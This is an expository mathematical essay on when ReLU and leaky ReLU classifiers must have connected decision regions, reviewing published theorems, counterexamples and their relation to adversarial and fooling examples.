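# Connected Decision Regions in ReLU Networks and Invalid Generalisation

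## What decision regions are and what the claim says

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. For a neural network, the input x is a point in R^d, the space of all lists of d real numbers. For example, MNIST, a standard test set of handwritten digits, consists of grey-scale images of 28 by 28 pixels, so d is 784. Every image of that size is a point in this space, whether it shows a digit or static. The network computes a score for each of the m classes, f_1(x) to f_m(x), and returns the class with the highest score.

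For training, the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities: p_j(x) = exp(f_j(x)) / Σ_k exp(f_k(x)). The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is −log p_y(x), where y is the correct class, so lowering the loss means raising the correct score relative to the others. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the class with the highest score also has the highest probability. Because the probabilities sum to one over the listed classes, the network cannot answer "none of these". Even static gets a label unless the designer adds a reject option, which lets the classifier decline all its classes.

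The hidden layers are between the input and the scores. A unit in a hidden layer takes a weighted sum of the outputs of the previous layer, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the result through an activation function. The most common one, ReLU, outputs max(t, 0). Leaky ReLU does the same for positive t but multiplies negative t by a small positive slope, such as 0.01. Leaky ReLU never sends two different numbers to the same output, while ReLU sends every negative number to zero. This difference makes the choice between them very important here, although it hardly matters in most applications. The width of a layer is the number of units in it, and how it compares with the input dimension d also matters here.

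### Regions and their shapes

The decision region of class j is the set of all inputs x for which f_j(x) is larger than every other score. The regions fill all of R^d except the points along the borders where the top scores tie.

For d = 2, imagine an endless sea with two round islands. The network labels the islands "cat" and the water "dog". A region is connected if a continuous path can join any two of its points without leaving it. The water is connected, since a boat can get from any part of it to any other. The cat region is not connected and has two components, one per island. Each island is bounded, meaning that it fits inside some circle, and the water is unbounded. Each island is also simply connected, which means that any loop drawn on it can shrink to a point without leaving the island. The water is not simply connected, because a loop around an island can't shrink to a point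 without crossing land.

If a causeway joins the two cat islands, the cat region becomes connected, and the points under the causeway change from dog to cat. The definition sets no minimum width for the causeway, so a region can be connected by a very thin strip while almost all of its area sits in two separate lumps.

A two-dimensional picture can mislead because connecting one class may disconnect the other. If the water were a channel running between two continents, any causeway across it would cut the channel in two, so land and water could not both be connected. In three or more dimensions, and especially in 784, a path can usually go over or around an obstacle.

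### Errors close to the data and errors far from it

Two kinds of error come up throughout the literature on this claim. One occurs on adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that a network mislabels them while a person sees the same thing. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that they could make a network misclassify an image by adding a perturbation that a person can hardly see, which they computed by maximising the network's prediction error. The same perturbation could also cause an error in a different network trained on a different subset of the data, so the weakness was not specific to one training run. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still describes an adversarial example as a natural-looking input x̃, at a very small distance ||x − x̃|| from a real example x,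 for which the network gives a wrong output.

Fooling examples came a year later. Anh Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, took convolutional networks that performed well on MNIST or on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and searched for images that those networks would label with high confidence. They searched with evolutionary algorithms and with gradient ascent, which climbs a class's score step by step. Many of the results meant nothing to a human viewer. The networks gave such images labels with 99.99% confidence, and white noise could come out as a lion. (The paper appeared at a conference in 2015, and later authors usually cite it under that year.)

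An adversarial example is a point where the dog region comes far too close to a picture of a cat. A fooling example lies in a part of the input space that contains no pictures of anything, but it still falls in some class's region. The main problem is the 99.99% confidence rather than the label, since a softmax classifier has to assign every input to some class.

### Where the claim comes from

Researchers were studying which networks can have disconnected regions before ReLU networks, and in the 1980s they analysed networks of threshold units, which output 1 when their weighted sum passes a set value and 0 otherwise. Each unit cuts the input space in two along a hyperplane (a line if d = 2, a plane if d = 3). In a 1987 introduction to the field, Richard Lippmann wrongly stated that a network with a single hidden layer could form only convex regions, which contain the straight line between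 any two of their points. Aarts, Zwietering and Wessels (1992), in *Exact Classification With Two-Layered Perceptrons*, list three groups who had produced counterexamples by hand, one of which was Huang and Lippmann himself.

In *Partitioning capabilities of two-layer neural networks* (1991), which followed conference work from 1989, Makhoul, El-Jaroudi and Schwartz showed that one hidden layer can produce not only non-convex regions but also very many disconnected ones. In 2018, Quynh Nguyen and colleagues credited them with the result that, with threshold units, a disconnected region needs a first hidden layer of at least d + 1 units.

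Weenink (1991), in *Aspects of Neural Nets*, gives the smallest case, with a one-dimensional input x and two numbers a < b. One hidden unit switches on when x < a, the other when x > b, and the output unit accepts x if either is on. The accepted region therefore has two separate pieces, everything left of a and everything right of b. The network uses two hidden units, which is d + 1 for input dimension d = 1.

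Fewer units don't suffice because the accepted region is then in one piece. We can label each cell that the hyperplanes cut out of the input space with a string of zeros and ones recording which hidden units are on. With p units there are 2^p possible strings, and by Weenink's count, all of them correspond to real cells if p is at most d and the hyperplanes lie in general position. The output unit accepts a cell when the weights of the units that are on add up to more than some threshold. From any accepted cell, we can switch on the units with positive weights and switch off those with negative weights, one at a time. The total never falls, so every cell along the way is accepted, and each lies just across one hyperplane from the cell before. Every accepted cell leads in this way to the same final cell, so the accepted cells are all connected.

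The argument fails at p = d + 1, because there are only 2^(d+1) − 1 cells and one string has no cell. Shonkwiler, in *Separating the Vertices of N-Cubes by Hyperplanes*, illustrates this with three lines in the plane, which make seven cells, while three units allow eight strings. Suppose the lines form a triangle, each unit is on when the input is on the triangle's side of its line, and the output accepts a cell when at most one unit is on. The accepted cells are the three wedges that touch the triangle only at its corners. A cell with all units off would connect them, but no point is on the far side of all three lines from the triangle. Makhoul's group called such missing cells virtual cells. In Weenink's example, the virtual cell is the one where x is below a and above b.

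The "general position" condition is needed because two units with parallel boundary lines in the plane can accept everything outside the strip between them, and that region is disconnected with only d units. Weights drawn at random almost never give parallel lines, but any theorem of this sort has to rule the case out. Work on modern networks does so by requiring weight matrices to have full rank, which means that they lose no more dimensions than their shape requires.

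Makhoul and co-authors also remarked that their results bear on networks with smooth units. Much later, *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions* (Quynh Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein, 2018) proved a result for deep pyramidal networks, in which the first hidden layer is no wider than the input and no later hidden layer is wider than the one before it. These networks produce only connected regions if their activation function belongs to a class that includes leaky ReLU. The paper also connected this result with adversarial manipulation. If a region must be connected, a path between two of its parts may have to run through inputs that belong to another class, and an attacker can look for errors along that path. *When Can Neural Networks Learn Connected Decision Regions?* (Trung Le and Phung, 2019) then examined the necessary and sufficient conditions.

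The theorem does not hold for plain ReLU. Quynh Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this and give a counterexample, a ReLU network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two units each, and two outputs. The network is as narrow as the theorem requires but still has a disconnected decision region.

The version of the claim that concerns ReLU networks comes from a different Le, Minh Le (2019). *Robust Deep Neural Networks Inspired by Fuzzy Logic* cites the 2018 paper as having identified "the tendency of ReLU networks to create connected classification regions" and calls this a likely source of adversarial examples. Le may be right about the tendency, but the theorem doesn't establish it. The theorem concerns what certain narrow networks with other activations cannot do, whereas a tendency would have to be observed in trained networks. The theorem also doesn't cover the ReLU network that Le used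 as his baseline on MNIST, because that network uses plain ReLU and its first layer is too wide. The layer has 16 channels with 5 by 5 kernels, which at the usual stride of one pixel comes to at least 9,216 units for 784 inputs.

The term "invalid generalization" also comes from Le, who uses it for both adversarial and fooling examples, since in both the network confidently extends a label to inputs that should not have it. He blames connected regions only for adversarial examples. For fooling examples, he suspects what he calls the distributed nature of the networks. The output of a ReLU unit grows the further an input lies on the active side of the unit's boundary, and noise typically lies far from boundaries, so it tends to produce strong activation. This second argument concerns how far regions extend and how confident the network is far from the boundaries. A region's extent is independent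 of whether it is connected, since a connected region can be bounded and both pieces of a disconnected region can extend to infinity, as they do in Weenink's example. Citing Le for the view that connection causes invalid generalisation in general therefore merges two arguments that he made separately.

### Three claims in one

What remains is a chain of three statements, and each needs its own evidence:

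1. The decision regions of the network are connected.
2. The connection runs through inputs that belong to other classes or to no class.
3. The connection causes the network's errors.

For a narrow leaky ReLU network with full-rank weights, one can prove from the architecture that decision regions are connected. The architecture doesn't settle the question for the wide ReLU networks that people train in practice, so researchers have to measure whether the regions are connected.

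A connected decision region can still be correct, because connectedness doesn't determine which inputs a path through the region contains. If you film a dog while walking around it, the frames trace a path through image space from a picture of its nose to a picture of its tail, and almost every point on that path is a picture of a dog. A network that labels the whole path "dog" has generalised well. Connectedness suggests invalid generalisation only if the path has to leave the pictures of dogs, and then it matters where the path goes. A path through pictures of cats would mean that the network mislabels real cats, but a path through static would mean only that it labels static, which a softmax classifier without a reject option does whether or not its regions are connected. The evidence therefore has to include some judgement of what the inputs along the path are and how confident the network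 is about them.

Causation is the hardest of the three to establish. A causeway through cat territory contains errors by construction, but it might be so thin or so far from any real photograph that no user or attacker would ever reach it. Errors also occur without a causeway. A small detached pocket of "dog" next to a cat photograph contains adversarial examples, and it makes the dog region less connected. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argue instead that the main cause of adversarial examples is that networks behave too much like linear functions. If a score is w·x, moving every coordinate of x by a tiny ε in the direction of the sign of its weight raises the score by ε(|w_1| + … + |w_d|). With hundreds of pixels, this increase can be large even though no single pixel has visibly changed.

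A purely linear classifier also has convex regions, which are always connected. Both explanations therefore predict errors in the same network, so finding adversarial examples there doesn't support one over the other. Distinguishing them requires networks that differ in only one of the two properties, such as two networks that are equally linear around the data, where only one has disconnected regions.

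## Checking whether the architecture forces connected regions

For some networks, the layer widths and the activation function are enough to determine whether the decision regions are connected, without any measurement. *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions* contains two theorems of this kind, 3.10 and 3.11. They concern feedforward networks, in which each layer takes input only from the layer before it. The weights of each layer form a matrix, and the output layer has no activation function. Let n_1, n_2, …, n_(L−1) be the widths of the hidden layers, in order.

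Theorem 3.10 has these conditions:

1. d ≥ n_1 ≥ n_2 ≥ … ≥ n_(L−1), so the network is pyramidal.
2. The activation function in every hidden layer is continuous and strictly increasing, and its outputs range over all real numbers.
3. The weight matrix of every hidden layer has full rank.

If all the conditions hold, the decision region of every class is connected. A class the network never predicts has an empty region, which counts as connected. The theorem has no condition on the output layer, so the number of classes doesn't matter. It applies to both trained and random weights.

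Leaky ReLU meets the second condition. ReLU fails it in two ways, since it is flat for negative inputs and never outputs a negative number. Some other common functions are strictly increasing and fail only the last part of the condition, because their outputs don't cover the whole real line. The sigmoid's outputs lie between 0 and 1, softplus is a smooth version of ReLU with only positive outputs, and ELU equals t for positive t but levels off towards −1 for negative t. Theorem 3.11 covers these functions in networks with a single hidden layer, as long as n_1 ≤ d, the activation function is continuous and strictly increasing, and the weight matrix has full rank.

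### The proof, from the scores back to the input

The proof of Theorem 3.10 starts with the output y of the last hidden layer. Each class's score is a linear function of y plus a constant, so class j scores higher than class k exactly when y satisfies a linear inequality. The points that satisfy it form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a hyperplane. The set V_j of points where class j scores higher than every other class is an intersection of these half-spaces, so it is convex and therefore connected.

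The next step undoes the activation function σ. Because σ is continuous, strictly increasing and takes every real value, it has a continuous inverse defined on the whole real line. Continuous maps preserve connectedness, so V_j remains connected when this inverse is applied to each coordinate.

Then one undoes the multiplication by the weight matrix. Suppose the layer computes h(x) = Wᵀx + b, from a space of m' dimensions to one of n dimensions, where n ≤ m'. With full rank, every point y of the smaller space has at least one x behind it, and the complete set of solutions of h(x) = y is

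W(WᵀW)⁻¹(y − b) + ker(Wᵀ).

The kernel, ker(Wᵀ), is the set of vectors that Wᵀ sends to zero, so moving an input along the kernel doesn't change the layer's output. If U is a connected set in the smaller space, the inputs that map into U form a tilted and stretched copy of U, extended without limit along the kernel. This set of inputs is connected, because you can get from any one of them to another by following the copy of a path in U and then moving along the kernel.

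Lemma 3.9 in the paper combines these two backward steps for one layer. Applying it to each hidden layer, from last to first, carries V_j back to the decision region of class j in the input space.

Theorem 3.11 needs one more step, because a sigmoid layer can output only points inside a box. One has to discard the part of V_j outside the box before taking the preimage through the layer. V_j and the box are both convex, so their intersection is convex, and the rest of the proof still holds. With a second hidden layer, this argument no longer works in general. The preimage in the earlier layer's output space is connected but may not be convex, so its intersection with that layer's box may be disconnected.

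Quynh Nguyen and colleagues state only that the regions are connected, but their proof also shows that every non-empty region under either theorem is contractible, meaning that one can shrink it continuously to a point without leaving it. A non-empty convex set has this property. Undoing the activation function preserves it, since that deforms the set without tearing or gluing, and undoing the matrix only adds straight directions that one can shrink again. Contractible regions are also simply connected, but the reverse can fail in three or more dimensions, where a hollow shell around a ball is simply connected (a loop can slide around the ball) but not contractible. A network that meets the conditions therefore can't make one class surround an island of another, as the water surrounded the cat islands in the earlier example.

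### Breaking the width and rank conditions

Together, the conditions ensure that each hidden layer can output every point of its space. If a layer can reach only part of its space, the pulled-back set must be restricted to that part, which can split the set into separate pieces.

The paper shows this for a layer that widens. Its example has two inputs, hidden layers of one and two units, and two scores (2-1-2-2 for short), with a leaky ReLU of slope 0.5. The single unit in the first hidden layer computes u = σ(x_1 + x_2), and the next layer computes σ(u) and σ(−u). With the paper's output weights,

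f_1 − f_2 = σ(u) + σ(−u) − 1 = |u|/2 − 1,

so class 1 wins when u is above 2 or below −2. The first layer halves negative sums, so in terms of the input, class 1 wins where x_1 + x_2 is above 2 or below −4. (The paper prints "and" between these inequalities, which no point could satisfy, although it describes the region correctly as disconnected.) The region consists of two half-planes with a band of class 2 between them. In the second hidden layer, the pairs (u, −u) fill only a line in the plane, and this line passes through the winning set, leaves it and enters it again.

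The theorem's width condition compares each hidden layer with the one before it. The paper's abstract describes a pyramidal network more loosely, as one in which no layer has more hidden units than the input dimension. The 2-1-2-2 network fits the abstract's description but violates the theorem's condition.

A weight matrix without full rank has the same effect as a layer that is too narrow, because its outputs fill only a line or plane within the layer's space. In the paper's example, both hidden units depend on the same coordinate, and the network assigns one class to both sides of a band.

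If the first hidden layer has d + 1 units, disconnected regions become possible even with full rank. Quynh Nguyen and colleagues showed this by training leaky ReLU networks with one hidden layer on points in the plane, where one of the two classes occupied separate patches. Networks with two hidden units produced little more than a straight dividing line, those with three produced a disconnected region, and disconnected regions appeared more easily with more units.

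A short calculation confirms it for every d. The d + 1 hidden units σ(x_1), σ(−x_1), σ(x_2), …, σ(x_d) have a full-rank weight matrix, and we can choose output weights that make f_1 − f_2 equal to σ(x_1) + σ(−x_1) − 1. For a leaky ReLU with slope α, this is (1 − α)|x_1| − 1. The network then predicts class 1 where |x_1| > 1/(1 − α), which is two separate half-spaces, so the width limit in the theorems is exact.

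### What goes wrong with plain ReLU

The narrow ReLU network that Quynh Nguyen and colleagues give as a counterexample also has full-rank hidden weight matrices, so it breaks only the condition on the activation function. Its first hidden layer computes a = max(x_1, 0) and b = max(x_2, 0). The second computes

y_1 = max((a + b − 1)/√2 + 1, 0) and y_2 = max((b − a − 3)/√2, 0),

and the scores are f_1 = 1 − y_1 and f_2 = −3y_2. Three points on the vertical axis give the following values:

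| Input (x_1, x_2) | y_1 | y_2 | f_1 | f_2 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.293 | 0 | 0.707 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 2) | 1.707 | 0 | −0.707 | 0 | 2 |
| (0, 5) | 3.828 | 1.414 | −2.828 | −4.243 | 1 |

A change of class along one straight path doesn't prove that the region is disconnected, since another path might go around. Here no path can, because every path from (0, 0) to (0, 5) crosses the line x_2 = 2. At every point on that line, y_2 is zero and y_1 is at least 1.707, so the network assigns class 2.

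Unlike leaky ReLU, ReLU merges many inputs into one output and never outputs a negative number. The merging doesn't disconnect regions, because the output stays the same along the straight line from any point u to ReLU(u), so all the inputs that ReLU merges into one point remain connected. The contiguous region is split by the lack of negative outputs. In the counterexample, undoing the second hidden layer gives a connected set in the plane of a and b, with a notch whose two sides join only where a is below −1. The first layer can't output a negative a, so removing the values it can't output removes the part that joins the two sides and leaves two separate pieces.

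If we keep all the weights but replace ReLU with a leaky ReLU of slope 0.01, Theorem 3.10 applies and the region of class 1 must be connected. But a now reaches −1 only when x_1 reaches −100, so the passage between the two pieces lies to the left of x_1 = −100. Near the origin, the two networks look almost the same. The theorem guarantees a path but doesn't limit how far away it runs.

The counterexample also partly answers a question the paper left open, which is whether Theorem 3.10 extends to activation functions such as ELU and softplus that increase strictly but don't take every real value. For large c, ELU(ct)/c and softplus(ct)/c each differ from ReLU(t) by at most 1/c at every t. With rescaled weights, an ELU or softplus network can therefore match the scores of the ReLU counterexample as closely as we like over the whole plane. Class 2 leads by at least 0.7 along the line x_2 = 2,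 so the barrier remains if the error is small enough. Narrow ELU and softplus networks with two hidden layers can thus have disconnected regions too. This argument doesn't extend to the sigmoid, because its outputs are bounded.

Trung Le and Phung proved that a ReLU network has only connected regions if it has a single hidden layer that is no wider than the input and has a full-rank weight matrix. The winning set and the set of possible ReLU outputs are both convex, so their intersection is connected, and the merging doesn't disconnect the region, for the reason given above.

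For deeper ReLU networks, the proof that decision regions are connected requires extra sign conditions. If a layer has as many units as the one before it, the inverse of its weight matrix must have no negative entries, and that inverse times the bias must have no positive entries. Each layer can then output every non-negative point, so no part of a region has to be removed as unreachable. The second layer of the counterexample violates both conditions. With 200 units in each of two successive layers, all 40,000 entries of the inverse would have to be non-negative, and nothing in ordinary training favours that.

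Their theorem for deeper sigmoid, tanh, softplus and ELU networks has even stricter conditions. Between layers of equal width, the weight matrix and its inverse must both have no negative entries, and they point out that this holds only for a diagonal matrix times a permutation matrix. Each unit would then only rescale the output of one unit in the previous layer, which makes the theorem nearly useless for trained networks.

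Theorem 18 in the same preprint is a general criterion that a tester shouldn't rely on. It applies to networks of any width whose activation function has a continuous inverse, such as leaky ReLU. According to the theorem, a class's region is connected exactly when the score vectors that the network can produce with that class scoring highest form a connected set.

This fails when a wide network folds the input. Four leaky ReLU units can compute the scores f_1 = |x_1| − 1 + x_2 and f_2 = x_2. The network then predicts class 1 where |x_1| > 1. This region consists of two separate half-planes, but both map onto the same connected half-plane of score vectors. The proof draws a straight segment between two outputs of a hidden layer without checking that the network can produce the points in between. In the narrow networks of the paper's other theorems, the possible outputs of each layer form a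 convex set, so this gap does not affect those theorems.

### Unbounded components and the limits of the input

A weaker restriction still applies to deep ReLU networks. In *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks*, Beise, Dias Da Cruz and Schröder (2018) proved that if no layer is wider than the input, every component of every decision region is unbounded. The theorem holds for ReLU and for any continuous, strictly monotonic activation function, and it does not require full rank or layers that keep narrowing. In the ReLU counterexample above, the region of class 1 has two components, both unbounded.

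Their definition of width takes the maximum over all layers, including the output, so the number of classes must not exceed d either. Some such condition is necessary. For example, with two inputs, no hidden layer and the four scores 0, x_1 − 1, x_2 − 1 and −x_1 − x_2 − 1, the first class has the highest score exactly inside a triangle. This is consistent with Theorem 3.10, since a triangle is connected. The condition rarely matters for image classifiers, which usually have far more inputs than classes.

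The proof for ReLU derives the unbounded directions by following a component's points forward through the layers. If no unit ever switches off, the hidden layers act on the component as one invertible linear map (after a tiny change to the weights if necessary), and the last layer has too few half-spaces to enclose anything. If some unit does switch off at a point, making its input more negative never changes its output, which gives a direction in which the class never changes.

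An unbounded component must reach the edge of any box that contains some of it. For images, the natural box is the range of valid pixel values, from black to white. Beise and colleagues show that a region can be connected in the whole space but disconnected inside such a box. Their example is a ReLU network with two inputs, one hidden layer of two units and a single score whose sign decides the class. In the square where both inputs lie between −1 and 1, the score is −0.25 at (−1, −1), −1.25 at (−1, 1), and positive wherever x_2 = 0. The negative class therefore has two pieces within the square. The pieces join outside it, for example through (−2, 0). They note that the example is easy to adapt to leaky ReLU.

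The path that Theorem 3.10 guarantees between two images may pass through images with pixels darker than black or brighter than white, which no image file contains. If an attacker can only submit valid images, the theorem alone doesn't guarantee a path they can use.

Beise and colleagues also tested whether the restriction shows up in training. They sampled points from two spheres with the same centre, one inside the other, and trained ReLU networks to tell them apart in d = 2, 3, 8 and 20 dimensions, using 1, 2 or 10 layers and 100 training runs for each setting. No network with width d classified every test point correctly. Some networks with width d + 1 did, although several settings in 8 and 20 dimensions never produced one. The theorem predicts the failures at width d, since the region for the inner sphere must be unbounded and therefore has to cross the outer sphere somewhere. A suitable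 network exists at width d + 1, so the failures there must have come from training.

On image data, by contrast, fully connected networks with two to five hidden layers reached 100% training accuracy at widths far below the input dimension. This held for MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures and a set of handwritten letters. Decision regions have plenty of room to extend to infinity between a finite set of images, so a perfect fit to the training set is no evidence that a network is free of these restrictions.

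### How many components a wider network can have

For networks wider than d, the theorems bound the number of components or show how large it can become. *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements* (Grigsby and Lindsey, 2020) studies ReLU networks with a single output, which assign one class when the output is above a chosen threshold and the other when it is below. If such a network has one hidden layer of d + 1 units, each region has at most one bounded component for all but finitely many thresholds.

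The reason is easiest to see in the plane, where each of the three hidden units switches from off to on across a line. Unless some of the lines are parallel or all three meet at a point, they form a triangle and cross only at its corners. The score is linear in each area between the lines, so its maximum over a bounded component of the upper class must occur at a corner. If there were two such components, each would contain a corner, and an edge of the triangle would join the two corners. The score is linear along that edge and above the threshold at both ends, so it is above the threshold along the whole edge, and the two components would be one. The same argument works in d dimensions, where d + 1 hyperplanes in general position have d + 1 corners and an edge joins every pair. The argument doesn't limit the number of unbounded components.

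When every hidden layer has at least 2d units, the number of components can grow very quickly with depth. *Topological Expressivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Ergen and Grillo, 2023) gives a construction in which a hidden layer of 2d units folds the unit cube once along each coordinate axis, like a sheet of paper, so that 2^d smaller cubes land on top of each other. Each later layer folds the result again. The last hidden layer then produces alternating positive and negative rings, and unfolding the cube copies this pattern into every small cube. With two inputs and two folding layers of eight units each, there are 256 small squares. In general, if M is the product of 2⌊n/2d⌋ over the widths n of the folding layers, the number of components can grow in proportion to M^d times the width of the last hidden layer, which must have at least 4d units for this estimate. Two hidden layers suffice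 for any number of components if they are wide enough.

Ergen and Grillo proved that a small enough change to all the weights leaves at least as many components inside the cube. These regions therefore don't depend on finely tuned weights, and such networks occupy a positive volume of the weight space. By contrast, a tiny random change destroys the rank-deficient examples. The proof doesn't show whether training ever finds weights that fold the input so neatly. As a next step, Ergen and Grillo suggest studying how the number of components varies over the weight space.

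They also give an upper bound on the number of components. A ReLU network is linear on each of a finite number of convex cells, so it can't have more components than cells. For a fixed number of layers, this bound grows only polynomially with the widths, but it is far too loose to be useful for images. For a two-class ReLU network with 784 inputs and one hidden layer of 200 units, the bound allows up to 2^200 components, while the theorem by Trung Le and Phung gives exactly one for each class that occurs.

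More recent bounds, in Beshkov's (2026) *Constructive Bounds for the Topological Expressivity of Neural Networks*, concern the shapes that the set of all outputs of a ReLU network can have. For example, a hidden layer of 3d + 2 units and an output layer of d + 1 units are enough to turn a d-dimensional input space into a set with the topology of a sphere, and Beshkov conjectures that d + 1 hidden units would be enough. Such results don't determine the shape of decision regions. In the folding example that refuted Theorem 18, the set of outputs was a half-plane, but one class had two separate regions.

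### Applying the conditions to a given network

Checking a network starts with counting the units in each layer and comparing the counts in layer order. For a convolutional layer, the count is height times width times the number of channels, because each channel at each position is a separate unit. Quynh Nguyen and colleagues note that their theorems apply to convolutional layers as well as fully connected ones. Batch normalisation, which rescales the values in each channel, becomes a fixed linear step after training and causes no problem unless it multiplies a channel by zero. Networks with max-pooling or with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, do not have the form that the theorems assume.

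The next things to check are the activation function and then the rank of each weight matrix. The rank can be found from the matrix's singular values, which are the factors by which it stretches space along its main directions. A matrix has full rank if its smallest singular value exceeds zero by clearly more than the rounding error. Matrices without full rank have zero volume in the space of all matrices, so trained networks almost always pass this check, but a method that removes weights or compresses layers could produce a network that fails.

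The table applies these checks to several networks with full-rank weight matrices. All but the last classify MNIST images into ten classes.

| Hidden layers | Are all regions connected? | Is every component unbounded? |
|---|---|---|
| 200 leaky ReLU units | Yes, by Theorem 3.10 | Yes |
| 200 ReLU units | Yes, by Le and Phung | Yes |
| 200 and 200 ReLU units | No guarantee | Yes |
| 200 and 300 leaky ReLU units | No guarantee | Yes |
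| 1,000 leaky ReLU units | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| ResNet-50 | No guarantee | No guarantee |

Quynh Nguyen and colleagues trained the network in the first row until it made no errors on the training images. Each digit has a single region, which is simply connected and unbounded. Replacing the network's leaky ReLU with plain ReLU changes none of these answers, but adding a second ReLU layer of the same size removes the guarantee of connectedness.

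ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier with 50 layers, fails nearly every check. Its usual input is a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, or 150,528 numbers. The first convolution outputs 64 channels of 112 by 112 values, or 802,816 units, which is more than five times the input dimension. The network also uses ReLU, max-pooling and skip connections.

A network that fails the checks may still have connected decision regions. The construction by Ergen and Grillo doesn't show that ResNet-50's regions are disconnected, because it needs free choice of all the weights and at least 2d units in every hidden layer, where d is the number of input values. ResNet-50's last convolutional stage outputs 100,352 values, fewer than the input has, and a convolution has to use the same weights at every position.

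## Why training joins regions that could stay apart

Cross-entropy depends on the network's scores at the training points and nowhere else. For n training examples (x_i, y_i), it is the average of −log p_{y_i}(x_i), and its gradient with respect to a weight w is

(1/n) Σ_i Σ_k (p_k(x_i) − [k = y_i]) · ∂f_k(x_i)/∂w,

where [k = y_i] is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Scores at all other inputs change during training only because the same weights produce them. Weight decay, a common extra term that penalises large weights, doesn't bring in any other inputs either.

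A network without a reject option must assign a class to every input, including those between and beyond the training points. The loss is the same whether two pieces of a class join in a part of the space with no data or another class separates them there. Whether the trained network joins them therefore depends on what the architecture allows and on which of the many low-loss networks the optimiser reaches.

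### Two blue blocks with a red band between them

*Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions* gives an example with two classes of points in the plane. Red points have x_1 between −1 and 1, and blue points have x_1 between −2 and −1 or between 1 and 2. Both classes have x_2 between −0.5 and 0.5, so the data form a strip with red in the middle and blue at both ends.

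The paper gives a network with two leaky ReLU units that separates the classes. The units compute σ(x_1 − 1) and σ(−x_1 − 1), the blue score is their sum, and the red score is the constant −2α, where α is the slope for negative inputs. The rows of the first weight matrix are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the matrix has rank one and the output does not depend on x_2. The network predicts blue in two separate half-planes, where x_1 is above 1 or below −1. Between them, the blue score is also −2α, so the classes tie over the whole red band. Raising the red score slightly makes the network predict red there.

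The following calculation is not in the paper. Take α = 0.1 and a red score of −0.19 instead of −0.2, and change the rows of the first matrix to (1, 0.005) and (−1, 0.005). The matrix now has full rank. Between the blocks, both units receive negative inputs, so the blue score is

0.1(x_1 + 0.005x_2 − 1) + 0.1(−x_1 + 0.005x_2 − 1) = −0.2 + 0.001x_2.

This exceeds −0.19 when x_2 is above 10. Everything above that height is blue, so the two blue pieces are connected, as the theorem requires. They join 9.5 units above the nearest data, in a data set that is only one unit high.

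On the right-hand block, the network predicts blue where x_1 > 1.011 − 0.006x_2, and the left-hand block mirrors it. The network therefore misclassifies about 1.1% of blue points and no red ones. If we keep the red score at −0.19 but restore the rank-one matrix, the error rates are the same, because the tilt of the boundary averages out over the height of the strip. The two networks have the same expected accuracy on this data, although only one has a connected blue region. We can make the error as small as we like without moving the join, by bringing the red score closer to −0.2 and shrinking the 0.005 in proportion.

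More generally, if the rows are (1, a) and (−1, b), the blue score between the blocks is −0.2 + 0.1(a + b)x_2. If a + b is positive, the pieces join above x_2 = 0.1/(a + b), and if it is negative, they join the same distance below the strip. They stay apart only if a + b is zero, which is also the only case in which the matrix lacks full rank. A tiny change to the weights is therefore enough to connect the region, but the smaller the change, the further away the pieces join.

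Confidence in the join is low at first. At (0, 20), softmax gives blue a probability of only 50.2%, but at (0, 1000) both units are active and the probability is 99.97%.

### Whether the best possible region is disconnected

Quynh Nguyen and colleagues describe the ideal blue region in this example as disconnected. "Ideal" here refers to the Bayes-optimal classifier, which picks the more probable class at each input and so makes as few errors as possible. They also think the Bayes-optimal regions of real tasks are unlikely to be connected, which is their main reason for recommending a layer wider than the input.

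However, the Bayes-optimal classifier is defined only where data can occur. In the band example, no point has x_2 above 0.5, so a classifier can label everything above that line blue without making any extra errors. This classifier is as optimal as one that continues the red band forever, and its blue region is connected. Whether an optimal region is connected in the whole plane therefore depends on how the classifier labels inputs that never occur.

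The objection is weaker if data can occur everywhere. Suppose blue points come equally from two Gaussian distributions centred at (−3, 0) and (3, 0), red points come from one centred at (0, 0), and all have unit variance in each direction. Blue is then the more probable class wherever |x_1| is above about 1.73, whatever the value of x_2, so the optimal blue region is disconnected. But relabelling everything above x_2 = 10 as blue joins the two pieces and adds less than 10⁻²³ to the error rate, which is too little for any test set to detect. In three or more dimensions, a very thin tube can usually join the pieces with almost no loss of accuracy.

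The argument for width therefore holds only if the optimum is disconnected and a narrow network can't make its joins thin enough, or place them far enough from the data, to avoid harm. The networks of width d in the two-sphere experiment by Beise and colleagues had this limitation. Whether narrow networks must also have harmful joins on image data is an empirical question.

Quynh Nguyen and colleagues anticipate part of the objection. They accept that digits don't fill the image space and that the classifier must also label everything else. A designer could add a background class to handle this, but they argue that disconnected regions would then matter even more. In the band example, the background class would surround each of the two blue blocks, and any join between them would be an error. This reply is correct for the ideal classifier, but the training loss would again depend only on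 the background examples that someone had collected, and in 784 dimensions a join can easily pass between those examples.

### Why trained weights rarely have low rank

The set of matrices without full rank has zero volume, but an optimiser could still converge to one. Quynh Nguyen and colleagues give three reasons why it would not: the training sample is noisy, stochastic gradient descent adds noise by using a few examples at a time, and people often stop training early. When they trained a network on the band data, its first matrix had full rank and its blue region was connected.

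In the band example, sampling noise almost always moves a away from zero at the first training step. At a = b = 0, the gradient of the loss with respect to a is an average of x_2 over the data, weighted by factors that depend only on x_1 and the label. This average is zero over the full distribution, because x_2 is as often positive as negative, but it is almost never exactly zero over a finite sample. Its size shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the sample size, so more data tends to weaken this effect but doesn't remove it.

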